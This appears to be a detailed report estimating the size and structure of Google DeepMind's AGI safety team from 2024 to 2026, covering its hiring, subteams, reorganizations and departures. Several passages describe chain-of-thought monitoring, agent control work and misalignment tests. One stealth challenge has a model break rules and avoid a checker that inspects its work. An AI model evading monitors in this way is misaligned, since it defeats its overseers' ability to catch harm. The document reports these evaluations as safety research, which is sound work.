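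Shah wrote that ASAT had evolved from the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams, which had recruited together in 2022. ASAT still consisted of AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety, and it had the same four leaders and sponsor as in August 2024. He also wrote that DeepMind had had an AGI safety team since 2016, a date the lab had not given when Business Insider asked about the group.

The best clue to the boundary is a footnote in which Shah compared Google's spending on technical AGI safety with that of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder of the field. For Google, he included only the operating costs of the people "motivated by AGI safety in particular". He excluded other teams whose research was clearly relevant, such as those working on robustness, as well as AI governance, such as Allan Dafoe's team.

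Dafoe was one of ASAT's four leaders, so a count of everyone who reported to those leaders could include his governance staff, while a count based on Shah's footnote would exclude them. The strategy and governance team was separate from the two alignment teams in 2022 and may still have been outside the technical group in 2025, although Shah was adding up costs and might have grouped staff differently for a headcount.

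The round was for research scientists and research engineers. Software engineers with some machine learning experience could apply for the engineering posts. Shah expected the first batch of recruits to be mainly engineers, but planned to keep the applications and hire a more even mix later in the year. One reader worried that the preference for engineers made principled safety research an afterthought. Shah replied that the round was "a small fraction of our overall team size" and only corrected a minor imbalance.

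That phrase is the closest thing to a number for the round. If "a small fraction" means about a tenth, a team of 30 to 50 would have been hiring 3 to 5 people. A fifth would mean 6 to 10, but few people would call a fifth small. This estimate covers only the first batch, so it can't be compared directly with the net gain of 8 to 14 people reconstructed for the first part of 2024.

Shah wanted more staff. He wrote that "by far our biggest resource bottleneck is people" and that no current project was short of computing power. He expected a given percentage increase in people to have about ten times the impact of the same percentage increase in computing power. By that estimate, adding two researchers to a team of 40 would have about ten times the impact of 5% more computing power.

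He limited this estimate to increases of less than 25%. He thought that if the team grew by more than that quickly enough, an additional person could make it less effective, presumably because experienced members would spend too much time training newcomers. A quarter of 30 to 50 people is about 8 to 12. The team had grown by 37% in less than eight months of 2024, so Shah may have kept the new hiring round small on purpose. Google may also have approved only a few posts.

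It is hard to count ASAT's vacancies from the job listings, because the listings also covered Gemini Safety. Applicants had to choose one of the two teams, which held different interviews, but a reviewer could pass an application to the other team. ASAT's predecessors had recruited only for London in 2022. ASAT now offered posts in San Francisco, Mountain View, London and possibly New York, while Zurich was listed only for Gemini Safety.

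Shah thought ASAT would probably not hold another public hiring round that year. By the time he spoke to Wiblin, the team's need for software engineering had grown relative to its need for machine learning research. It still had some vacancies, including one for an engineer to run dangerous-capability tests and write reports on them.

At the same time, Google DeepMind's security team was hiring engineers to work on AI control, which aims to prevent a model from causing serious harm even if it is misaligned. These engineers would work closely with ASAT but would not count toward its headcount.

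Shah also told Wiblin that a flood of AI-assisted applications had made the team less likely to advertise jobs openly. If the team recruits more through private contacts, outsiders will have fewer job ads to track its hiring with.

### Applied Interpretability

ASAT announced a subteam called Applied Interpretability while the lab was still taking applications for other safety posts. The subteam would use models' internal activity to make Google's products safer. A likely first project was building and testing probes for Frontier Safety that would detect people using a deployed model to help with cyberattacks.

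The subteam planned to judge its methods by whether they beat simpler ones, such as rewriting the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. If a probe did no better than the simpler method, the researchers would move to a different problem. They also had to consider side effects. Retraining a model to recognize misuse may change how it answers ordinary questions, but a probe only reads the model's internal activity, so a slightly less accurate probe could still be the better choice.

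Applied Interpretability was a new subteam of Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team. At first it would consist of one of Nanda's existing researchers, who would run it from day to day, and one recruit, who would formally report to Nanda. ASAT's total already included the researcher, so the two-person subteam would add only one person to ASAT. The notice invited both scientists and engineers to apply, so ASAT may have hired more than one person in the end.

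The work wasn't entirely new either, since the same researcher had already worked with Gemini Safety to put safeguards based on internal activity into production models. Much of that project involved making such methods run inside Google's highly optimized systems, and later projects could reuse that work. Nanda's team had recently deprioritized sparse autoencoders after disappointing results, so some members presumably had time for other projects.

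The recruit could expect to spend about half the time on new research and half on implementing known methods. Counting only the research would be a poor measure of the team's contribution to safety, because the subteam's whole purpose was to get methods into use.

A list of ASAT's subteams is a weak guide to the number of people in each. Members could generally choose their own projects, as in the Alignment Team of 2022, although Frontier Safety assigned people to tasks somewhat more often. A subject could therefore gain three researchers in a month without anyone joining the team or changing managers.

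### The April 2025 paper and its authors

One of Shah's goals for 2025 was to publish a roadmap for AGI safety, which the team had already drafted internally. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published that April, is almost certainly that roadmap. Shah was the first of its many authors. Another, Google DeepMind research scientist Samuel Albanie, discussed the paper with podcast host Daniel Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*.

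The paper's subjects match ASAT's structure fairly well. It covers misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and Frontier Safety was already developing safeguards against that. It also covers misalignment, the main concern of AGI Alignment, and proposes amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge the work of other AI systems. The security measures in such a plan would need the lab's security staff. These subjects suggest which teams had to help carry out the plan, but they are only indirect evidence of who wrote the paper.

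Albanie contributed mainly to the section on assumptions. The plan assumed that AI development would continue much as before for about five years, with more computing power and research producing better systems. It also assumed that AI could surpass human ability and that very capable systems might arrive soon, although the date was uncertain.

Another assumption was that capabilities would improve fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort increased. Filan pointed out, and Albanie agreed, that progress could still be fast. If AI began to do much of the research, total research effort could rise very quickly, and capabilities could rise with it within months.

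The uncertainty about dates affected staffing. Albanie said the lab kept some diversity in its research, even though some projects would make little sense if AI advanced very fast. A team of a few dozen people that spreads its work this way will have many small groups, which helps explain how ASAT could form a subteam of only two people.

As with the 2017 paper on human preferences, the author list can include people outside the team and omit members who were working on something else.

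The timing also weakens this list as evidence of growth in 2025. Albanie said his section was written late in 2024, and Shah hoped to tell the February applicants by the end of March whether they would get an interview. Hardly anyone hired in that round could have started in time to contribute.

### What outsiders could count

The survey Shallow Review lists seven safety groups at Google DeepMind, but outsiders can't easily tell who in them belongs to ASAT. Some groups, such as amplified oversight and interpretability, clearly belong. But the Causal Incentives Working Group includes researchers who don't work for Google, and the survey lists tasks such as banning accounts and making models harder to trick under the mitigations group. Shah excluded work on adversarial robustness from his range in 2024, so some people in the mitigations group might not count as ASAT.

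The list is independent of Shah's range of 30 to 50 in that it does not repeat it, but it includes no total that could confirm it. Assuming six people in each of the seven groups would give 42, which is within his range, but only because of the assumed group size. Assuming ten would give 70.

One online database puts the lab's safety staff at 120 in June 2025, based on an estimate of 100 to 150. It cites no source showing whom the figure covers or who made the estimate.

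Outsiders can count publications more reliably than they can count staff. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute compares AI companies' safety practices, included a collection of technical safety research up to November 8, 2025. The collection listed 30 works from Google DeepMind, 34 from Anthropic and 19 from OpenAI. It excluded research aimed mainly at improving capabilities, papers on hallucinations, and the documents that accompany new models.

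In a footnote to his February notice, Shah guessed that Anthropic's safety team was substantially larger than Google DeepMind's, although the two companies had published similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024. If publications were proportional to staff, Google DeepMind's team would have been almost 90% as large as Anthropic's. Shah also thought OpenAI's team had probably been about the same size as Google DeepMind's before people began to leave it, yet OpenAI had published fewer papers. He made the comparison, which he called "very dumb", to argue that his own team was productive. His guesses are not firm evidence of the other teams' sizes, but they show that a paper count establishes little about how large a team is.

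Outside collaborators make paper counts an even less reliable guide to the team's size. Around ten members of ASAT did substantial mentoring, and over the previous year they had supervised about 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. That is nearly as many as the institute credited to Google DeepMind in its whole collection, so the collection must have left many of them out. A broader collection could make the team look far more productive, or far larger, even if its staff had not grown.

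### The staffing question in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute also sent the companies a questionnaire for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), with nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Google DeepMind did not return it. According to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), only OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, submitted responses for that edition.

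Google DeepMind did complete the survey for the next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published in December. The institute praised the lab for doing so and for sharing details of its whistleblowing policy, and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had also responded.

The December survey asked each company to describe the teams that worked primarily on technical AI safety research and to estimate how many full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers each team had. It also asked companies to distinguish the immediate safety of their products from research on future risks, and to count each person once, in their main team.

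This would have resolved several of the uncertainties in Shah's range. Someone who worked for both ASAT and Gemini Safety would be counted in only one of them, and the two kinds of work would be counted separately. The count would exclude managers, policy staff and most of the responsibility staff. The instructions were still slightly ambiguous, because companies were asked for full-time equivalents but told to count people as in a headcount.

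Z.ai reported 20 to 30 people, the only staff number in the answers that the Future of Life Institute published. The figure is hard to use for comparison because Z.ai named its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, and post-training usually includes work on making a model more useful as well as safer. OpenAI described its research areas and named two leaders, and Anthropic named several teams.

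The survey shows no answer from Google DeepMind to the staffing question, though the lab did respond elsewhere. When asked about safeguards for models used inside the company, it described a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depended on the product and the type of harm. The lab may have declined to give staff numbers or skipped the question, and the missing answer is not evidence that the team was large or small.

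The index's grades don't show how many people work on safety at Google DeepMind. In December, a panel of eight experts gave the lab a C, with a score of 2.08 on a scale where an A is worth 4. They graded it on 35 indicators, including the quality of its risk assessments and its support for outside research, but not the number of safety staff. The lab received another C in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with 2.01, but the slightly lower score is not evidence that its safety teams had shrunk.

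ASAT was hiring in 2025, and at least one of the posts it advertised was for a new subteam. The numbers of people who joined, left or transferred from other parts of Google are unknown. The team's leaders do not appear to have published a new total that year, so their latest figure was still the range from August 2024.

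## January to July 2026: a new summary of the work without a headcount

In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar published ASAT's first major summary of its work in nearly two years. They described the research in detail but gave no headcount to update that range, and no growth rate. Readers of the companion hiring post asked about research methods and a recent graduate's chances of getting a job, but nobody mentioned a headcount or growth rate in the discussion.

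### Old and new areas of work

Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team was now in the "midgame" and focused more on getting its methods into production. The table below lists the areas in their summary. It also includes stress testing, which has no heading of its own in the summary but which the hiring post describes as relatively new.

| Area | New or continuing | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
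| Deep Alignment | New | Studying how post-training affects the safety of Gemini |
| Stress testing | New | Planned: more realistic attempts to defeat safeguards |
| Agent control and monitorability | An old idea, but a priority for experiments only since about 2024 | Monitors for AI agents inside Google |
| Interpretability | Continuing, with different methods | Investigating why a model behaved suspiciously |
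| Amplified oversight | Continuing | Experiments with debate, mostly unpublished |
| Alignment evaluations | Not described as new | Automated audits that look for sabotage |
| Frontier Safety | Continuing, but now shared with many other teams | Risk assessments of new Gemini models |
| Causal alignment | Continuing | A proof that generally competent agents must learn a model of the world |

The team can take on a new area without hiring, since members can change projects. Farquhar and Shah expected a growing share of the team's effort to go into putting its research into practice, mainly through Deep Alignment and control. That share could grow even if the team stayed the same size.

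Deep Alignment also makes the 2024 range harder to update. Shah excluded people who worked on present-day safety from that range, but Deep Alignment works on current Gemini models. Its members expect their results to carry over to future systems that can speed up AI research, and they want near-future versions of Gemini to be safe in case they do such research themselves. Shah would presumably count the members because they belong to his team, but an outsider who applied his 2024 rule literally might leave some of them out.

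The work on monitoring came to depend on people outside the team. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A common objection to monitoring this text was that it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer. ASAT's researchers replied that this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the text. They argued that on tasks that take a lot of reasoning, the model has to use the text as working memory, so a monitor should find useful information there.

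The team tested this argument in experiments, then worked with Google's security teams to build monitors into the AI agents the company uses internally.

### How Frontier Safety spread across Google

The same thing happened on a much larger scale to Frontier Safety, which many other teams at Google had joined since 2024. One reason is that the Framework's rules had expanded. The second version, from February 2025, clarified which security measures and safeguards the lab should have at each level of dangerous capability, and added a section on misalignment. The third version added harmful manipulation that September. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version. Of the three, only Dragan had been one of ASAT's leaders.

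The next update, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover less severe risks than the Critical Capability Levels. The lab now has to test for dangerous capabilities, protect a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft, limit misuse and learn from incidents after release. A research team of a few dozen people could hardly do all this alone.

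Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is an example of how the lab divides the work. The lab concluded from tests in several areas that the model had not reached any Critical Capability Level. Shah and Farquhar later identified who had done the research behind some of these tests.

The tests for misalignment came from ASAT and consisted of eleven challenges for situational awareness and four for stealth. In one stealth challenge, the model plays a customer support agent that can work faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and avoid them. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. The lab also drew on ASAT's research to check whether people could still follow the model's chain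 of thought, and rated 99.98% of the transcripts comprehensible.

A partner team developed the approach to cyberattacks. To estimate what an attacker might save by using AI, the lab went through more than ten major attacks, each with one or two experts who estimated the cost of every phase. It also worked with an outside organization on a set of 50 hacking challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest, enough to trigger an alert, but none of 13 newer and more realistic ones. Cybersecurity experts reviewed the results before the lab decided that the model was still below the critical level. Google DeepMind's Cybersecurity team separately analyzed outside testers' results.

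Another partner team studied harmful manipulation in an experiment with 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to change their views, and others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers then compared how much the two groups' opinions and behavior had changed. When Wiblin asked about the published results, Shah said that a separate team had done the work and that he couldn't say much about it.

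Google DeepMind did not credit the rest of the work to a named team. The lab used question sets and expert red-teaming to find out whether Gemini 3 Pro could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five tasks from a public benchmark to test whether the model could do machine learning research. Shah said "we" had improved the weapons tests, but "we" might mean ASAT or the whole lab.

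ASAT also helped prepare the assessment. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), so the final decision involved still more people.

### Why a count of the function needs working time

Counting only ASAT leaves out the partner teams, but counting everyone who contributed to the assessment would treat an expert who helped for an afternoon the same as an engineer who ran tests all year.

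In 2024, a hypothetical company has a ten-person safety team working full time on risk assessment, and five people in other departments who each spend a tenth of their time on it. By 2026 the team is the same size, but 60 people in other departments now each spend a tenth of their time on it.

| What the company counts | 2024 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the safety team | 10 | 10 | 0% |
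| Everyone who contributes | 15 | 70 | 367% |
| Full-time equivalents | 10.5 | 16 | 52% |

The first figure shows none of the growth, and the second greatly exaggerates it. The 52% is the best measure of how much more work the company does, but calculating it requires knowing how much time the 60 colleagues spend on risk assessment. Google DeepMind has not published how many people worked on the Gemini 3 Pro assessment or how many hours they spent on it.

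Even Google might find the hours hard to estimate. Under the Framework, the lab fully assesses a new frontier model before its first public release and may run lighter checks on later versions. A specialist could be busy with this work for several weeks before a launch and then do none of it for months, so the estimate would have to cover at least a year.

Security work is even harder to count. An engineer who protects Gemini's weights helps meet the Framework's requirements, but Google would want to keep competitors from stealing its most valuable models anyway. Counting all of that engineer's time would make Frontier Safety look much larger than counting only the extra work the Framework requires. Either method is reasonable if whoever publishes the figure explains which one they used.

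### Shah's manager and Dragan's new role

In June 2026, the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours published an interview with Shah that contains the clearest public account of where ASAT stands in the company. Wiblin recorded it on December 4, 2025, so Shah's remarks about staff and managers describe the team about seven months before the July posts.

Wiblin asked, on behalf of his audience, whether ASAT could veto a model's training or release. Shah said its role was advisory. If he thought something was wrong, he would go to his manager, Anca Dragan, and if she agreed, she would take it one level higher and recommend against the launch. Sundar Pichai could still overrule them. Shah disliked the idea that a safety team needs hard power over the rest of the company, and saw his job as giving decision makers the right information.

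He also mentioned that Dragan, who "started out as the head of safety", was now co-lead of Gemini post-training. In 2024, "everyone who reports to Anca Dragan" was a fairly good definition of the lab's safety organization. After her move, the same definition could include many people whose main job is to make Gemini more useful, so a comparison with 2024 could show a large increase that had nothing to do with safety.

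Shah said that Dragan had significant influence in her new role, so ASAT may have gained a more powerful advocate without adding any staff. He did not say when she had changed jobs, whether anyone had replaced her as head of safety, or what had happened to the AI Safety and Alignment organization.

ASAT's leadership also appears to have changed. It had four leaders in early 2025, but Farquhar and Shah named only Shah as leader in July 2026. If Dafoe no longer helps lead the team, a count of everyone under its leaders would now exclude his governance staff, even if their work hasn't changed.

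Neither Shah nor Wiblin gave the size of the team. The closest figure in the interview is Wiblin's remark that about 30 Google DeepMind employees had written *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. This happens to match the lower end of Shah's range, but it is a count of authors, not team members.

Shah said that Google DeepMind as a whole was split fairly evenly between London and the San Francisco Bay Area, but that the safety team had always worked mainly from London. He said the team was expanding in the Bay Area, though most of its attention was still in London. Shah gave no numbers for either location, but a count of the London office in late 2025 would probably have included most of ASAT.

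### The July hiring post

Farquhar and Shah were recruiting for several roles "across all areas" of the team's recent work. In December, Shah had mentioned only a couple of open positions, so hiring had probably picked up.

The post doesn't show by how much. Farquhar and Shah thought of the job as a single role, "member of technical staff", which could suit either an engineer or a scientist. They wanted to hire excellent people first and then adapt the team to them. With that approach, a team could advertise for eight areas and hire three people. Separate application pages for the United States and Britain show where the jobs were, but not how many.

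In a footnote, they added that they had less flexibility than before because the team had taken on more ongoing responsibilities. They did not list these, which probably include risk assessments and monitors, since both need regular work as Google releases new models. If so, some recruits would have to take over existing duties, and a larger team might not have much more time for new research.

Anyone who applied in July was unlikely to start that month, because hiring usually took at least a couple of months. Applicants first had a CV review and a short interview. A fairly small number then had about four more interviews, and a very small number went on to meetings to match them with a team. The round is therefore little help in estimating ASAT's size at the end of July.

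The post also says that many of the team's alumni were working full time on safety, some elsewhere at Google DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. This can't be used to estimate how many employees had left. Farquhar and Shah mention the alumni while explaining why they encourage staff to advise outside researchers, so the word may include people who never worked for ASAT.

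### Why the 2024 range can't be projected to 2026

It is tempting to take the range of 30 to 50 people from August 2024 and apply one of the published growth rates. From August 20, 2024 to July 31, 2026 is 710 days, or about 1.94 years. If the team had kept growing by 39% a year, its size would have been:

30 × 1.39^1.94 ≈ 57 and 50 × 1.39^1.94 ≈ 95

With no growth, it would have had 30 to 50 people. If it had kept growing at the faster pace of early 2024, equivalent to 64% a year, it would have had about 78 to 131. The projections differ mostly because they assume different growth rates, and there is no published figure for growth after August 2024.

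Growth of 39% a year looks too high given the hiring evidence. At that rate, the team would have had a net gain of 27 to 45 people in just over 23 months, or between one and two a month. That is hard to reconcile with a public hiring round in February 2025 that Shah called a small fraction of the team, or with his remark that December that ASAT was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI. Private recruitment or transfers from other parts of Google could have made up the difference, but Shah and Farquhar mention no large transfer into the team.

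ASAT could even have shrunk while Google as a whole put more time into testing its models. As Frontier Safety work spread across Google, some of the people who did it in 2024 may have moved with it to other departments.

A new headcount would not be enough to calculate the growth rate without a definition of who it included. If Shah had announced in July 2026 that the team had 60 people, that would mean growth of about 43% a year from the narrow count of 30, but only about 10% a year from the wide count of 50.

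## August to December 2026: the 90-person responsibility team leaves Google DeepMind

In August 2026, it became public that another group at Google DeepMind, the responsibility team, had about 90 people, because Google was moving the team out of the lab. Shah and Farquhar had published their summary a few weeks earlier without a headcount.

### The new leadership and ASAT's managers

On August 5, before news of the transfer came out, Hassabis handed daily management of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, and became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would report to Pichai and oversee Gemini model development, "Frontier AI research", and the Gemini app and developer teams. They didn't mention the safety teams. "Frontier AI research" presumably means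 research on the most advanced models in general, so the phrase doesn't settle where Frontier Safety belongs.

Kavukcuoglu also sent staff a message, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He wrote that the lab's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, and that his main focus was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap.

The latest public statement about ASAT's place in the hierarchy is therefore Shah's from December 2025, when he named Anca Dragan as his manager. She was co-leading Gemini post-training, which is part of model development, so her reporting line probably now runs through Kavukcuoglu to Pichai. ASAT is unlikely to have followed Hassabis, who was to have few direct reports in his new role, according to News Anyway's *Alphabet tumbles 6% amid DeepMind leadership shake-up as Hassabis steps back* (2026), which cites Reuters.

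Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some employees thought the lab was losing influence within Google, since Hassabis had been its chief executive and Kavukcuoglu was only a senior vice president. Fortune (2026) reported that staff in the London office wondered whether Google was shifting power to its headquarters in Mountain View. ASAT has always worked mainly from London, so this could leave it farther from the people who decide on model releases, but it wouldn't by itself change the size of the team.

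### The move to global affairs

At an all-staff meeting on August 6, employees learned that some teams were moving out of Google DeepMind and into the wider company. Two people told Reuters this, according to CNA's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*. The plural "teams" suggests that several groups were leaving, but the responsibility team seems to be the only one anyone has named.

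The Wall Street Journal first reported the move in late August. According to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), the Journal's reporter Erin Woo had read the internal email announcing the change. The team, led by Helen King, was to join Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy, in early September. The published accounts predate the move, and no later account appears to confirm the day it took effect.

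Blueprint for Free Speech, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, published one of the fullest summaries of the Journal's report, *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. According to this summary, the team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including how chatbots affect them psychologically. Drecksler also lists radiological risks.

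Most responsibility work belongs in the broadest of the three circles of staff, but the team's checks on whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon are dangerous-capability testing. A count of Frontier Safety as a function should therefore include the people who do them, whichever division employs them.

When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, it did not name the team behind these tests. King's team now seems most likely to have run them, although it may have taken over the work later. King's team could also have been the "separate team" that Shah said studied harmful manipulation, since that research was about how chatbots affect people. Nobody at Google has publicly confirmed either guess.

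The other safety teams apparently stayed. 0dev's *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* lists teams for model behavior, privacy and security among those remaining in the lab. The evidence is weak because 0dev is an anonymous news digest that gives no source for the list. But it fits the other accounts, which mention research groups staying and don't describe any of ASAT's work as part of the transfer.

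This was the opposite of the April 2024 move, when Pichai brought the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into the lab. If any of those people were among the 90, a count of Google DeepMind's broad safety staff would have added them in 2024 and removed them in 2026, though their work may not have changed.

It is also unclear what happened to the lab's Responsibility and Safety Council, which King co-chaired. The council was already responsible for the ethical review of Google's most advanced models when Google split up its Responsible Innovation team in January 2024, according to celebsover50's copy of a press article from that time, *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. If King is still co-chair, one of the two people in charge of those reviews now works outside the lab; otherwise, Google has not announced her successor.

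### Independence and access

Members of the team told their managers that the move would make their research less independent and weaken their ability to detect threats. DIGITIMES specifies cybersecurity threats, although the other accounts don't list cybersecurity among the team's tasks. Staff also expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, which could make it harder to ask the right research questions.

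Suppose, for example, that developers improve a model's ability to plan laboratory experiments. Testers need to hear about this early enough to write new questions that check whether the improvement would help someone make a weapon. Otherwise, they may have time before the release only for last year's questions, which an unsafe model could pass.

Some staff were worried enough to ask for transfers to research teams that were staying in the lab, but Google refused. The refusals kept the team together, though they meant that some of the 90 people were moving against their wishes, which makes employees more likely to quit.

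King told the team that its work would not change. She promised that it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to Google DeepMind, and that publishing its research outside the company would remain important. These assurances appear in iXBT's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian news report that draws on the business site Quartz. Google said in a statement that many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products.

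The staff have the better argument about access. Google gave closeness to the models as its reason for the 2024 transfer, and it did not explain why this had become less important. King can probably guarantee formal access, such as an early copy of each model and the computing power to test it, but informal access, such as hearing about a change from a developer over lunch, is much harder to guarantee.

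The argument about independence is less clear-cut. Inside the lab, the team worked for people who wanted to release Gemini, so it was never fully independent of the product it assessed. In global affairs, it works for people who deal with governments and may not welcome a study showing that Google's chatbot harms some users. Which conflict of interest is worse depends largely on who can stop a test or hold back a paper, and Google has not said who can.

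Nothing published by December 2026 appears to show which side was right. King's promises are specific enough to check against the team's headcount a year later, how early it receives new models, and whether developers answer its questions, but outsiders can see only what the team publishes. Papers often take months to appear, so those from the autumn of 2026 would mostly describe work done before the move.

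The lack of public complaints since September doesn't show that the transfer went well. Some researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain have contracts that forbid them from ever criticizing the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The clause became widely known on October 21, after the research engineer Sofia Liguori told the BBC about it and the senior research scientist Andreas Kirsch posted the wording online. Both had resigned over Google's military work, and there is no sign that either belonged to a safety team.

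Dozens of employees then discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. On October 30 an executive told staff that Google would not enforce it against people who leave, and on November 3 a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer restricted criticism after employment. Existing contracts did not change. British law already voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as one about a danger to health and safety, but one employee thought that even an unenforceable ban could intimidate people. Google says it has always encouraged open discussion of safety, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

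It isn't known how many of the 90 people have this clause. A team member who has it could reasonably hesitate to tell a journalist that access to the developers had got worse. But the clause doesn't explain why ASAT has published no headcount since 2024, because stating a team's size is not a criticism of the company.

### Why 90 and 30 to 50 do not add up to a total

Adding the 90 people to Shah's range does not give a reliable count of Google DeepMind's safety staff before the transfer. The sum, 120 to 140, falls within the unsourced online estimate of 100 to 150 for June 2025, but this is little evidence that it is correct.

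The two figures are two years apart, so any sum has to assume that ASAT neither grew nor shrank after August 2024.

The figures also cover different kinds of work. Shah left out present-day safety, while King's team tests current models and studies the people who use them. Adding the figures together therefore doesn't measure the size of either effort. The total is also incomplete as a broad count, because neither figure includes Gemini Safety, which has never published its size.

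Some people may be counted in both figures. If 10 of the people who ran ASAT's dangerous-capability tests in 2024 later moved to King's team to test for chemical and biological risks, they would be among Shah's 50 people in 2024 and again among the 90 in 2026. The sum of 140 would then include only 130 different people. There is no evidence of such a move, but the spread of Frontier Safety work across Google makes it possible.

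An illustrative example shows what the transfer does to different counts. Assume that ASAT has 40 people, that the responsibility team has 90, that nobody belongs to both, and that these are the only safety staff at Google. The change inside the lab is then:

40 + 90 = 130 before the transfer, and 130 − 90 = 40 after it

90 ÷ 130 ≈ 69%

| Who is included | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
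| Members of ASAT | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| Safety staff inside Google DeepMind | 130 | 40 | −69% |
| Safety staff in global affairs | 0 | 90 | No percentage, since it starts from zero |
| Everyone at Google who does this work | 130 | 130 | 0% |

The lab's safety staff falls by 69%, though nobody has stopped working and the count by function, in the last row, does not change. A critic could use correct numbers to report a collapse in Google DeepMind's safety effort, and a company spokesperson could use correct numbers to announce that global affairs had built up a safety team of 90 within days.

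The 69% also depends on the assumed number of safety staff who stayed. With 30 people in ASAT, the lab's count falls by 75%, and with 50 it falls by 64%. If another 30 safety staff stay, for instance in Gemini Safety, the count falls by 56%, from 160 to 70. Nobody can calculate the true percentage without knowing the size of the teams that remained.

A count by function would not show a decline in the quality of the work. If the testers lost touch with the Gemini developers and began to miss new risks, as the staff feared, the count would still include the same 90 people and stay at 130.

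### Departures from ASAT

Two researchers who had worked on AGI safety announced in September that they were leaving, days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, publicly warned that AI could kill everyone.

Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer, wrote on September 14 that he had recently resigned from Google DeepMind, where he worked on AGI safety and alignment. He feared that humanity might be running out of time to prevent a catastrophe and wanted AI companies to coordinate on slowing development. Two days earlier, Josh Engels had written that he had left the lab's AGI safety team to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Both posts appear in DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026).

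Chughtai left in July, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (Abraham and Kalia, 2026). Engels wrote on September 12 that he had left three weeks earlier, which would be around August 22. Headlines about the two men could give the false impression that they quit together in response to Coxon's warning. A count of ASAT at the start of August should exclude Chughtai, and a count at the start of September should exclude both men.

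Neither man is reported to have blamed the transfer of the responsibility team. Engels said he had enjoyed his work at the lab and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He moved because he thought the stakes were high, and he planned to study how misalignment arises during training and whether existing safeguards are adequate, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. His departure shrinks ASAT by one person but doesn't change the number of people working on AI safety worldwide. Chughtai said his next job would be to help more people work on catastrophic risk, a role that a narrow count of researchers might leave out.

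If both belonged to ASAT, as their descriptions of their work suggest, their departures would shrink a team of 50 by 4% and a team of 30 by almost 7%. That may be close to normal turnover for a team whose members have often moved to other safety organizations. The public also hears mainly about people who leave with a warning, and rarely about researchers who go quietly to a competitor or join ASAT from another part of Google.

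The July hiring round would have added staff, and its first recruits could have started in September or October. Google does not appear to have announced how many people it hired for ASAT, or to have published a new headcount or hiring target for ASAT, Gemini Safety or Frontier Safety by December. If three recruits had started by the end of the year and nobody else had joined or left, ASAT would have been one person larger than before Chughtai and Engels left.

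## How the safety teams compare with the staff of Google DeepMind and Google

Whether a team of 30 to 50 people is small depends on the size of the staff it is compared with. The obvious comparison for ASAT is Google DeepMind's total staff, but Google does not appear to publish that number. The available totals, from journalists, a data company and a blog, differ widely.

### Staff totals for Google DeepMind

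DeepMind Technologies Limited, the lab's British legal entity, gives no staff number in its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, because other Alphabet companies directly employ the workforce. The report lists staff and related costs of £1,012 million, up from £826 million in 2023. That would pay for about 2,500 people at an average of £400,000 each, or about 4,000 at £250,000, but the report doesn't include the average. The company also doesn't cover the whole lab, since it had no branches outside Britain and its directors wrote that the merger with Google Brain had no effect on its operations.

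A better figure comes from a dispute over military contracts. In August 2024 TIME reported that nearly 200 of the lab's workers had signed a letter, dated May 16, asking Google to drop its contracts with military organizations. The signatures represented "some 5%" of the lab's headcount, which gives a total of about:

200 ÷ 0.05 = 4,000

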